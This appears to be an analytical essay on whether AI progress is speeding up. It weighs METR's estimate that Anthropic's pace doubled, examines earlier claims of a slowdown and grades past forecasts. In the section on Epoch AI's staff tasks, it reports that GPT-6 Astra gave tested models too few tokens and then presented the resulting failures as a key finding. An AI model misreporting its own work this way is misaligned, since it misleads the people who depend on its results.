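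The main public evidence of a change in pace comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before that.

Epoch AI's public scores show a similar change. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus (126.5, February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (146.9, September 2025), then by about 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast, from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (162.5, June 2026). This calculation uses only two models for each period, so it is no more reliable than the ones for o3, but it does not depend on Anthropic's own index.

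METR estimates overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks doubled, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The wide range is reasonable because different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speedup, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

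Mowshowitz reports that recent unreleased models raised the estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. These models do not fit an account in which scores jumped once, with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, and otherwise rose at the old pace, although one could argue for that account from public models alone. dprkay finds that a jump still fits quite well if the later slope is also 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. In that case, part of the 1.9 comes from a one-off jump rather than a faster pace.

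AECI may also miss some improvements. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model, Model 2, led by only 1.5 points on the index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. A general index can understate progress in a specialised model, even one that specialises in the research that produces later models.

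The exact speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and that the increase must plausibly come from AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

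Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the true speedup could be above or below two.

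Outsiders can check the trend on the index more easily than its cause. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it would not remove all doubt.

Some news reports described the finding too broadly. AP (2026), for example, summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR's figure covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it applies to other work.

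### The one-time-gain objection

Some of the acceleration may come from a one-time increase in the share of computation that companies use for reinforcement learning. A company that uses 1% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining can increase that amount a hundredfold while only roughly doubling its total computation. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for this reason.

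nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), applies the argument to METR's findings at Anthropic. The ECI frontier sped up in 2024 because OpenAI did, and Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If reasoning had doubled the pace and AI assistance had then doubled it again, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once, about a year apart. Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

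Following only the best score across all companies can also mislead, because that score can start rising faster without any company speeding up. Suppose company A starts at 130 and gains 6 points a year, while company B starts at 120 and gains 12. B overtakes A after 20 months, and the best score then rises twice as fast. As long as every company improves at a constant pace, growth in the best score can speed up this way but can never slow down.

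Revenue shows the same effect. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. But this effect cannot explain METR's main result, because that result compares Anthropic with its own past.

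A one-time gain could plausibly explain how Anthropic's acceleration began, and METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, months before the pace changed, so the gain would have to come from a later increase in training scale. Anthropic's best public score was also already rising by about 13 points a year, close to the reasoning frontier's 14. If Anthropic had only been catching up with OpenAI's methods, there would be little reason to expect 22 points a year. The one-time-gain objection would be much stronger if Anthropic's pace fell in 2027 while its use of AI in research kept growing.

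### Benchmark selection and shared errors

Researchers design new benchmarks around tasks that current models fail, and companies then train their models to overcome those failures. If new benchmarks make up a growing share of an index, its scores may rise faster even if models are not improving any faster at work that no benchmark covers. Lewis's finding that newer benchmarks in the ECI separate models more sharply is consistent with this explanation. Anthropic's index is vulnerable to the same problem, because its benchmarks are increasingly saturated and it will need new ones.

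This objection doesn't easily explain why OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times. A change in the tests should affect both companies' trends at about the same date. Training aimed at benchmarks could still explain the different timing if OpenAI started doing much more of it in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025.

The measures may also share the same errors, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. The ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index all consist largely of coding or mathematics and depend on S-shaped curves. AECI adds little independent evidence because it is a version of the ECI.

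The curve alone cannot have created the acceleration, because Epoch AI used the same kind of formula for its WeirdML index and found no acceleration. A shared bias in the choice of tasks is still possible. OpenAI's pretraining losses, which involve no exam questions, also improved much faster in 2026 than before. These losses cover only one company, but they make it less likely that the whole acceleration is an artefact of benchmarks.

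### Rising spending on computing power

AI companies have more computing power every year, but this explains an acceleration only if computing power has started to grow faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth like this can sustain a fast pace of progress without increasing it.

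Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check this in detail. Computing power could still play a larger role in future, since recent revenue growth gives companies more money to spend on it.

Cotra calculates how much AI would have to help for Anthropic's progress to double without faster growth in computing power. Capability growth comes partly from computing power and partly from better algorithms. If computing power accounted for a third to a half of the earlier growth and its contribution has not sped up, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. For a computing power share of *x*, the required factor is (2 − *x*)/(1 − *x*), which is 2.5 for *x* = 1/3 and 3 for *x* = 1/2.

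Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute),

a threefold increase in the rate requires nine times the labour when the computing power stays the same. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a factor of 4 to 9. As the easier discoveries run out, researchers need still more help to keep up the pace, which brings Cotra's estimate for the present to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. The match is interesting but weak evidence, because people often misjudge how much faster a tool makes them and several inputs to the calculation are guesses.

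### What each explanation predicts for 2027

If AI has caused the acceleration, better models should speed up research further, and the pace should keep rising. Cotra calls this compounding a reasonable default expectation and calculates that a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that shortages of computing power and good new ideas do not slow research first. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the details are redacted.

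The other explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | ECI frontier in 2027 | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up AI research | Rises by well over 14 points, and faster late in the year than early | Other companies speed up as they automate more research |
| One-time gain from reinforcement learning | Slows, perhaps towards the earlier 6 points a year | Anthropic slows even as AI does more of its research |
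| Benchmark selection | Keeps rising quickly as new tests join the index | Slower gains on tests that researchers fixed in advance |
| Errors shared by several indices | Keeps accelerating along with similar indices | No acceleration on measures with different tasks and methods |
| Faster growth in computing power | Follows spending, after some delay | Progress slows at companies that cut back |

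A year of data should be enough to detect the largest of these differences. With eight evenly spaced records in 2027 and the same scatter as before, the standard error of the pace would be a little over one point a year, small enough to easily distinguish a pace of 14 from one of 6 or 22. With only half a year of data and four records, the standard error would be about three points a year, and a pace of 20 might still be hard to tell from the old 14.

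This calculation assumes that the best models still fail enough of the tests in the index. If they don't, a flat line in 2027 could mean that the benchmarks no longer contain enough difficult questions.

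## Testing the claims that progress was slowing

In each of the last three years, well-informed people have argued that AI progress was slowing or would soon reach a limit. There are now enough results to test the claims from 2024 and 2025. Those from 2026 are harder to judge, and the most careful of them is not a claim that progress is slow.

### November 2024: larger models with smaller gains

In November 2024, Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati reported in The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of "GPT" AI Improvements Slows* that the language models behind products such as ChatGPT seemed to be improving more slowly. The main example was Orion, OpenAI's next large model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 and was not consistently better at programming.

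*OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) described similar trouble at other companies. Three people with inside knowledge reported delays and disappointing results in the race to outperform GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of ever larger models, said the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Companies had used up the easily accessible text. Large training runs also cost tens of millions of dollars, and researchers might not learn how good a model was until a run ended months later.

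Both articles were about pretraining. Most of the people Hu and Tong interviewed described a switch to another method, in which a model uses more computation on each answer. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, two months earlier. Noam Brown, who worked on it, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a poor guide to language models, but the example shows why researchers expected the switch to improve them. The broader claim that progress as a whole was slowing came from people retelling the story. The Decoder, for instance, wrote that language model development seemed to have "hit a ceiling".

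The best public scores did not support the broader claim even at the time. The frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) hardly moved in the year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, but it rose by about ten points between March and September 2024, so the slow year had ended before the articles appeared.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 8.8 points higher on the ECI than GPT-4o, which had come out nine months earlier. The full version of o1, from December 2024, had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 13.9 points higher. Reinforcement learning therefore improved scores more than the larger pretraining run did.

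Five weeks after the Reuters article, OpenAI demonstrated o3. The best score rose from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath and from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Wildeford recalls these results as shocking in *GPT-5*, though o3's release was slower and less impressive than the demonstration had led people to expect. Progress was also uneven across benchmarks. The best score on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, stayed at about 0.6, where 1 is the level of a human expert.

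The narrower claim about pretraining was probably right for 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell slowly over that period, and xAI's Grok 3, trained on 100,000 powerful chips, was not clearly better than its rivals. But it is hard to tell how much of the slowness came from weaker returns and how much from companies using their computing power elsewhere. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates, with very wide uncertainty, that a year after GPT-4.5 no company had done a substantially larger training run. Since February 2026, however, the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast as before.

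### August 2025: the disappointment with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and many users were disappointed. Within a week, the computer scientist Cal Newport drew on that disappointment to argue in a New Yorker essay, *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, that making models larger had stopped producing large improvements after GPT-4. He argued that companies had responded by tuning their existing models, which made them better at programming and certain tests but could not make them fundamentally more capable. If the sceptics were right, AI would advance steadily but gradually over the next few years.

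Newport also questioned what the benchmark scores showed. OpenAI's announcement contained more than two dozen charts, whereas the leap to GPT-4 had been obvious without them. Researchers at Apple had found that reasoning models' performance on puzzles fell to zero beyond a modest level of complexity. A group at Arizona State University called such reasoning a mirage that vanished outside the kinds of problem a model had trained on. If these groups were right, higher scores on reasoning tests would be weak evidence of general progress.

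How large a step GPT-5 looks depends on which model it is compared with. Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with those from GPT-3 to GPT-4, using the benchmarks prominent in each period, and found dramatic improvement both times. On the ECI, GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4 but only 3 points above o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. o3 had therefore already achieved nearly nine-tenths of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-4 had looked like a leap over GPT-3 partly because OpenAI released fewer models between them.

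GPT-5's gain over o3 was below trend, though not by enough to show a slowdown. It gained 2.9 points, or about 9 points a year, whereas the usual pace for reasoning models, 14 points a year, would have produced a gain of 4.4. Individual scores typically lie 1.2 points from the trend line, so a shortfall of 1.5 points between two models could easily be noise. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that GPT-5 beat OpenAI's earlier models on most benchmarks and rival models on some. Its performance depended heavily on reasoning effort, however. Willison (2025) quotes the researcher Ethan Mollick, who noted that GPT-5 came top of Artificial Analysis's ranking at high effort but ranked below the older GPT-4.1 at minimal effort.

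GPT-5 was also a poor test of whether larger models had stopped improving. *AISN 61*, a newsletter from August 2025, describes it as an improved GPT-4o for quick answers combined with a reasoning model similar to o3. AI Futures Project reports that outsiders generally guess that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share the same pretrained model. If so, GPT-5's modest gain is weak evidence of what a much larger pretraining run would have achieved. Greenblatt points out that OpenAI's choice to focus on reinforcement learning is still some evidence of what the company expected from such a run.

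Greenblatt had expected more from 2025 than GPT-5 delivered, but did not conclude that progress had slowed. METR's time horizon was still growing faster than its historical average, though well short of the eight hours that the most aggressive forecasts implied. Greenblatt also noted that the extra speed could have been a single jump when o3 was released, followed by a return to the older pace. Based on these observations, Greenblatt lowered the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%.

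A commenter objected that one model might not justify so large an update. OpenAI may have wanted a model cheap enough to serve hundreds of millions of people, rather than the most capable one it could build. The same objection applies to Newport's argument. A frontier measured across companies and over a year is less sensitive to one company's commercial decisions.

Over the following year, frontier models improved faster than either Newport or Greenblatt had expected. The best ECI score rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year. If Claude Fable 5.2's provisional score of 174 in November holds, the gain since GPT-5 will be about as large as the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, in half the time. Models also disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős, which is hard to reconcile with the view that their reasoning works only on familiar problems.

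Greenblatt had forecast that the time horizon would double about every 170 days. METR has put GPT-5's horizon at 138 or 214 minutes, depending on the task set. At Greenblatt's rate, the horizon would have risen from there to a 40-hour working week by some point between March and July 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly that level in September 2026, six to ten months early, though METR measured it on a newer set of tasks.

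Some of the sceptics Newport interviewed also gave figures that can be checked. The analyst Ed Zitron expected generative AI to be a $50 billion market, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, said $50 billion or perhaps $100 billion. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was already $30.4 billion at the end of 2025. If it grew 3.2-fold in 2026, as leading companies' revenue did in 2024, it would reach about $97 billion by the end of the year, and growth in the early months was much faster than that.

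Newport had a stronger case when comparing GPT-5 with what companies had promised. In a radio interview quoted in Georgetown University's *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR's All Things Considered*, Newport said that GPT-5 was not the transformative technology "we had been promised ever since GPT-4". Progress was indeed slower than forecast. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, which argues that progress has not stalled, similarly calls the reaction an example of expectations shaping reality. Mowshowitz, in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, rejected both the promises and the claim of a stall. Mowshowitz disagreed with people who thought GPT-5 had disproved the prospect of human-level AI in the near future, but would also have been very surprised if such AI had arrived by Anthropic's date of late 2026.

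### 2026: limits to scaling, and the missing explosion

The claims from 2026 are more about how much fast progress costs and whether it can speed up further progress. In November, a panel of 12 experts published the latest report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which appears every five years. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel credits scaling with the main advances since 2021 but thinks that new, high-quality data is running short and that computing power for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

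This argument closely resembles the one made in November 2024, and the two years since then count somewhat against it. If a shortage of data were already holding back pretraining, OpenAI's pretraining losses should not have started to fall faster in 2026. Better algorithms could explain the faster fall, however, which would fit the panel's forecast. The point about cost is stronger, because companies can keep up an expensive pace only while investors or customers pay for it. Neither point implies that frontier progress has slowed yet, and the panel warns that readers will find its report out of date.

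Rising costs can also accompany faster progress. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated while each unit of it has become more expensive. Suppose a ten-point gain on an index takes two years and costs $1 billion, and the next takes one year and costs $4 billion. Progress per year has doubled, but progress per dollar has fallen by three-quarters. People who speak of diminishing returns often mean progress per dollar, but listeners often think they mean progress per year.

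*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026) makes the most careful argument of this kind. Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist, expects AI to progress far faster than almost any other technology. The essay questions whether AI will improve itself so quickly that its abilities explode within a year, or even days. Naam estimates that the feedback loop, in which better AI helps to build still better AI, would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

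A simplified version of the loop shows what this estimate means. Suppose each unit of progress that people make allows AI to add *r* more units, which allow it to add *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*),

so AI's help speeds progress up by a fixed factor. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and the loop runs away. A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak has an *r* between 0.1 and 0.2, which would make progress only 11% to 25% faster.

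Several things could keep *r* small. According to Smith, Naam argues that AI can so far automate only short pieces of the research process, that each further improvement in AI speeds up research by less than the one before, and that faster progress requires exponentially more computing power and money. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where results are easy to check and where models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. The comparison is reasonable for making code faster or reducing a model's loss, but weaker for choosing a research direction, which is much harder to check.

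METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks after Naam's essay, points to a stronger loop. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take these estimates to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is about 1.74). In the simplified loop, a speedup of 1.7 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.41, which would make the loop 2.4 times too weak to run away, rather than 5 to 10 times.

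That gap is still large, but *r* should grow as AI takes over more of the research. Lifland and colleagues now expect that sometime in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. There are also reasons besides the redacted evidence to be wary of METR's figure. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public. Public scores do show a similar speedup at Anthropic, but they cannot show what caused it.

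One heading in Naam's essay makes the broader claim that there are no signs of acceleration. That was already doubtful in September 2026, because Epoch AI had found that its index began rising faster in 2024. Naam's main conclusion, that there is no runaway acceleration, does not depend on the broader claim and fits the evidence so far.

### Forecasts that were too fast, and too slow

Famous forecasts of fast progress have a poor record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five well-known predictions whose dates had passed by August 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. Elon Musk wrongly predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei wrongly predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code. The site picks the most attention-grabbing forecasts, so this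 record is not typical of forecasts in general. A forecast can also miss its deadline by only months. Anthropic says Claude was writing 80% of the company's own merged code by May 2026.

A survey of 421 people gives a fairer picture. They made their forecasts around the end of 2024, and half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were unusually optimistic about AI's abilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

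| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

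So in the year when Newport saw a stall, most scores ended at or above the level that a group of AI enthusiasts had predicted. The forecasters did have some help, because OpenAI demonstrated o3 while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, people who answered afterwards were generally more bullish. The revenue question started from an outdated figure, but even from the correct one of about $6.4 billion, growth of two to three times a year would have led to at most $19 billion.

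SWE-bench Verified was the only measure on which they were too optimistic. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were the reason, because other analyses had found errors in only 5% to 10% of the problems and different models had collectively solved 87% of them. OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in about 16% of the problems, which makes that explanation more likely.

AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year. It described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, its team calculated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They had forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Progress on time horizons was 66% as fast as in their published graph, which contained an error, but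 104% as fast as in a central run of the forecasting model behind the graph.

By November 2026, the same team was making the opposite error and underestimating the pace of progress. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had changed the team's forecasts only slightly. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. After METR's assessment, the team concluded that reality was five months ahead of this part of AI 2027. This reversal depends heavily on METR's central estimate. At the low end of METR's range, a total speedup of 1.3, AI's share would be only about 1.23, which would have been much less surprising.

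In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. That forecast proved too slow even sooner. METR's February estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, but Cotra explained in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

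Much of the error came from the assumed rate of growth. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. If horizons doubled every 165 days from then on, as METR first estimated for models since 2023, they would reach about 27 hours by the end of 2026. If they doubled every 131 days, as METR estimated in its January revision, they would reach about 42 hours, close to the working week that METR reported in November. The January forecast was therefore too low, and the revised guess of more than 100 hours will prove too high unless METR measures a much longer horizon before the end of the year.

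In the boldest forecast still open, Anthropic said in March 2025 that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027 (quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*). AI may already have reached that level in mathematics, but there is no comparable evidence for most other disciplines. The forecast will probably prove too early, though perhaps by less than its critics expected.

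### The claims and the verdicts

| Claim | Evidence offered | Verdict | What would have confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs bring smaller gains (The Information; Hu and Tong, November 2024) | Orion's small improvement on GPT-4; delays at several companies | Probably right about pretraining until early 2026; wrong about the frontier | For the frontier: the best ECI score, with reasoning models included, rising by less than 6 points a year in 2025 |
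| Language models have stalled (Newport, August 2025) | GPT-5's modest gains; doubts about reasoning benchmarks | Wrong about pace; right that GPT-5 fell short of what companies had promised | Slower gains across all companies in the year after GPT-5 than in the year before |
| Progress is faster than before but slower than the boldest forecasts (Greenblatt, August 2025) | A time horizon of about two hours instead of eight | Right at the time; the accompanying forecast has so far been too slow | The same figures; for the forecast, a doubling time of about 170 days from then on |
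| Scaling is running out of data and affordable computing power (AI100, as reported by Constantin, November 2026) | Shortage of new high-quality data; high costs | Unsettled; OpenAI's 2026 losses count against a present shortage of data | Pretraining losses that level off even as companies train larger models |
| There is no runaway acceleration (Naam, September 2026) | A feedback loop 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself | Holds so far, though the loop is probably stronger than Naam estimated | A pace that stays roughly level through 2027 while AI does more of the research |

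## Comparing benchmark gains with gains in actual work

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on a test that gave those two models and four others real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The test measured how good the models are at actual work, but a claim about pace requires evidence of how fast they are getting better at it.

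### Level and slope

Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 8 hours on benchmark tasks but only 30 minutes on work inside a company, and the benchmark horizon doubles every four months.

| | Benchmark | Company work | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8 hours | 30 minutes | 7.5 hours | 16 |
| In a year, if company work doubles every 4 months | 64 hours | 4 hours | 60 hours | 16 |
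| In a year, if company work doubles every 6 months | 64 hours | 2 hours | 62 hours | 32 |

The difference in hours grows enormously in both cases, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The ratio grows only if models improve more slowly at company work, and even then the company horizon quadruples within the year. A widening ratio is a reason to think that benchmarks exaggerate the pace of progress, but progress in actual work could still be fast.

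METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but in the same evaluation thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

### Epoch AI's staff tasks

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of Epoch AI's test, from October. The test uses tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Models have to gather their own context, whereas GDPval's prompts supply most of it. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

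The models may have met the easier criteria, so they were not necessarily 65% of the way there. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back each piece of work if a person had submitted it.

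The test is good evidence of how capable models are now, but it was not designed to measure how fast they are improving. "No model met the standard" would still be true if the best score rose from 65% to 95%. Epoch AI also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If nine tasks average 65% and a tenth is at 100%, the overall average is 68.5%, and removing the tenth task returns it to 65%. The average could stay at 65% for years while AI took over one task after another. The number of tasks handed over to AI would be a better measure of pace than the average.

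### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, estimates how often the company's agents complete, without human intervention, the tasks its researchers delegate to them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

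METR's logistic curve can turn these percentages into rough time horizons. The calculation below treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

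METR's public 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so it would grow 3.9-fold in the same seven months. On this estimate, agents' ability to do OpenAI's own research tasks grew quickly, but more slowly than the benchmark horizon.

The 80% horizon barely moved because success improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which made the curve shallower. It is also the less reliable of the two horizons, because it estimates success on 15-minute tasks from results on tasks of two hours or more. Each curve has only two points, too few to check whether its shape is right.

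The tasks also changed between March and October. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Shifting a fifth of all tasks from writing this code to monitoring would raise the average success rate by about 11 percentage points, even if the models had not improved. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents got better, which would hide some of the improvement. Without success rates for a fixed mix of tasks, it is unclear which effect was larger.

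OpenAI described its method in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. Open-ended tasks were probably the most likely to be excluded, so the measure favours tasks with clear results. The classifier could also become too generous as models improve, as the Center for AI Safety's judge did on the Remote Labor Index. The September success rates included tasks on which a person had helped. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention, so those rates do not form a single trend with the unaided rates from November.

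Researchers' use of agents is a much worse guide to the pace of progress. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Usage grew about fourfold in two months, while success on two-to-four-hour tasks took seven months to double. Researchers interviewed in the autumn still complained about agents' research judgment and "AI slop".

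The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings. This share can jump once models become good enough for people to trust them with the lead, so the increase does not mean that ability grew 26-fold.

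### Naam's comparison of benchmark and company horizons

Naam argued in November 2026 that charts of METR's time horizon badly mislead people about actual work. Naam converted models' ECI scores into expected 80% time horizons on METR's tasks, then divided these by the 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google.

| Horizon compared with company data | Ratio for OpenAI | Ratio for Google |
|---|---|---|
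| Estimated from ECI, for matching models | 33 | 41 |
| Estimated from ECI, for the frontier on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| In the original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes calculated above. The ratios for matching models then imply benchmark horizons of six to seven hours.

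The ratios above 100 are probably too high. METR found that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, could complete tasks of about 40 hours with a 50% success rate. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would be surprisingly close to that, since GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon. The same proportion would give GPT-6 Astra an 80% horizon of about seven hours, which supports Naam's 33-fold ratio for OpenAI. The gap is smaller at 50% success, where 40 hours is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes calculated for October.

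One of the three objections Naam's essay responds to is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. When the frontier gains 14 ECI points a year and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, each doubling corresponds to about four points. An ECI score that is three points too high would inflate the estimated horizon by a factor of about 1.6. The largest systematic error ErnestScribbler reports in METR's human times is a factor of 2.3. If both errors exaggerated the gap, a ratio of 33 would still be about 9 after correction.

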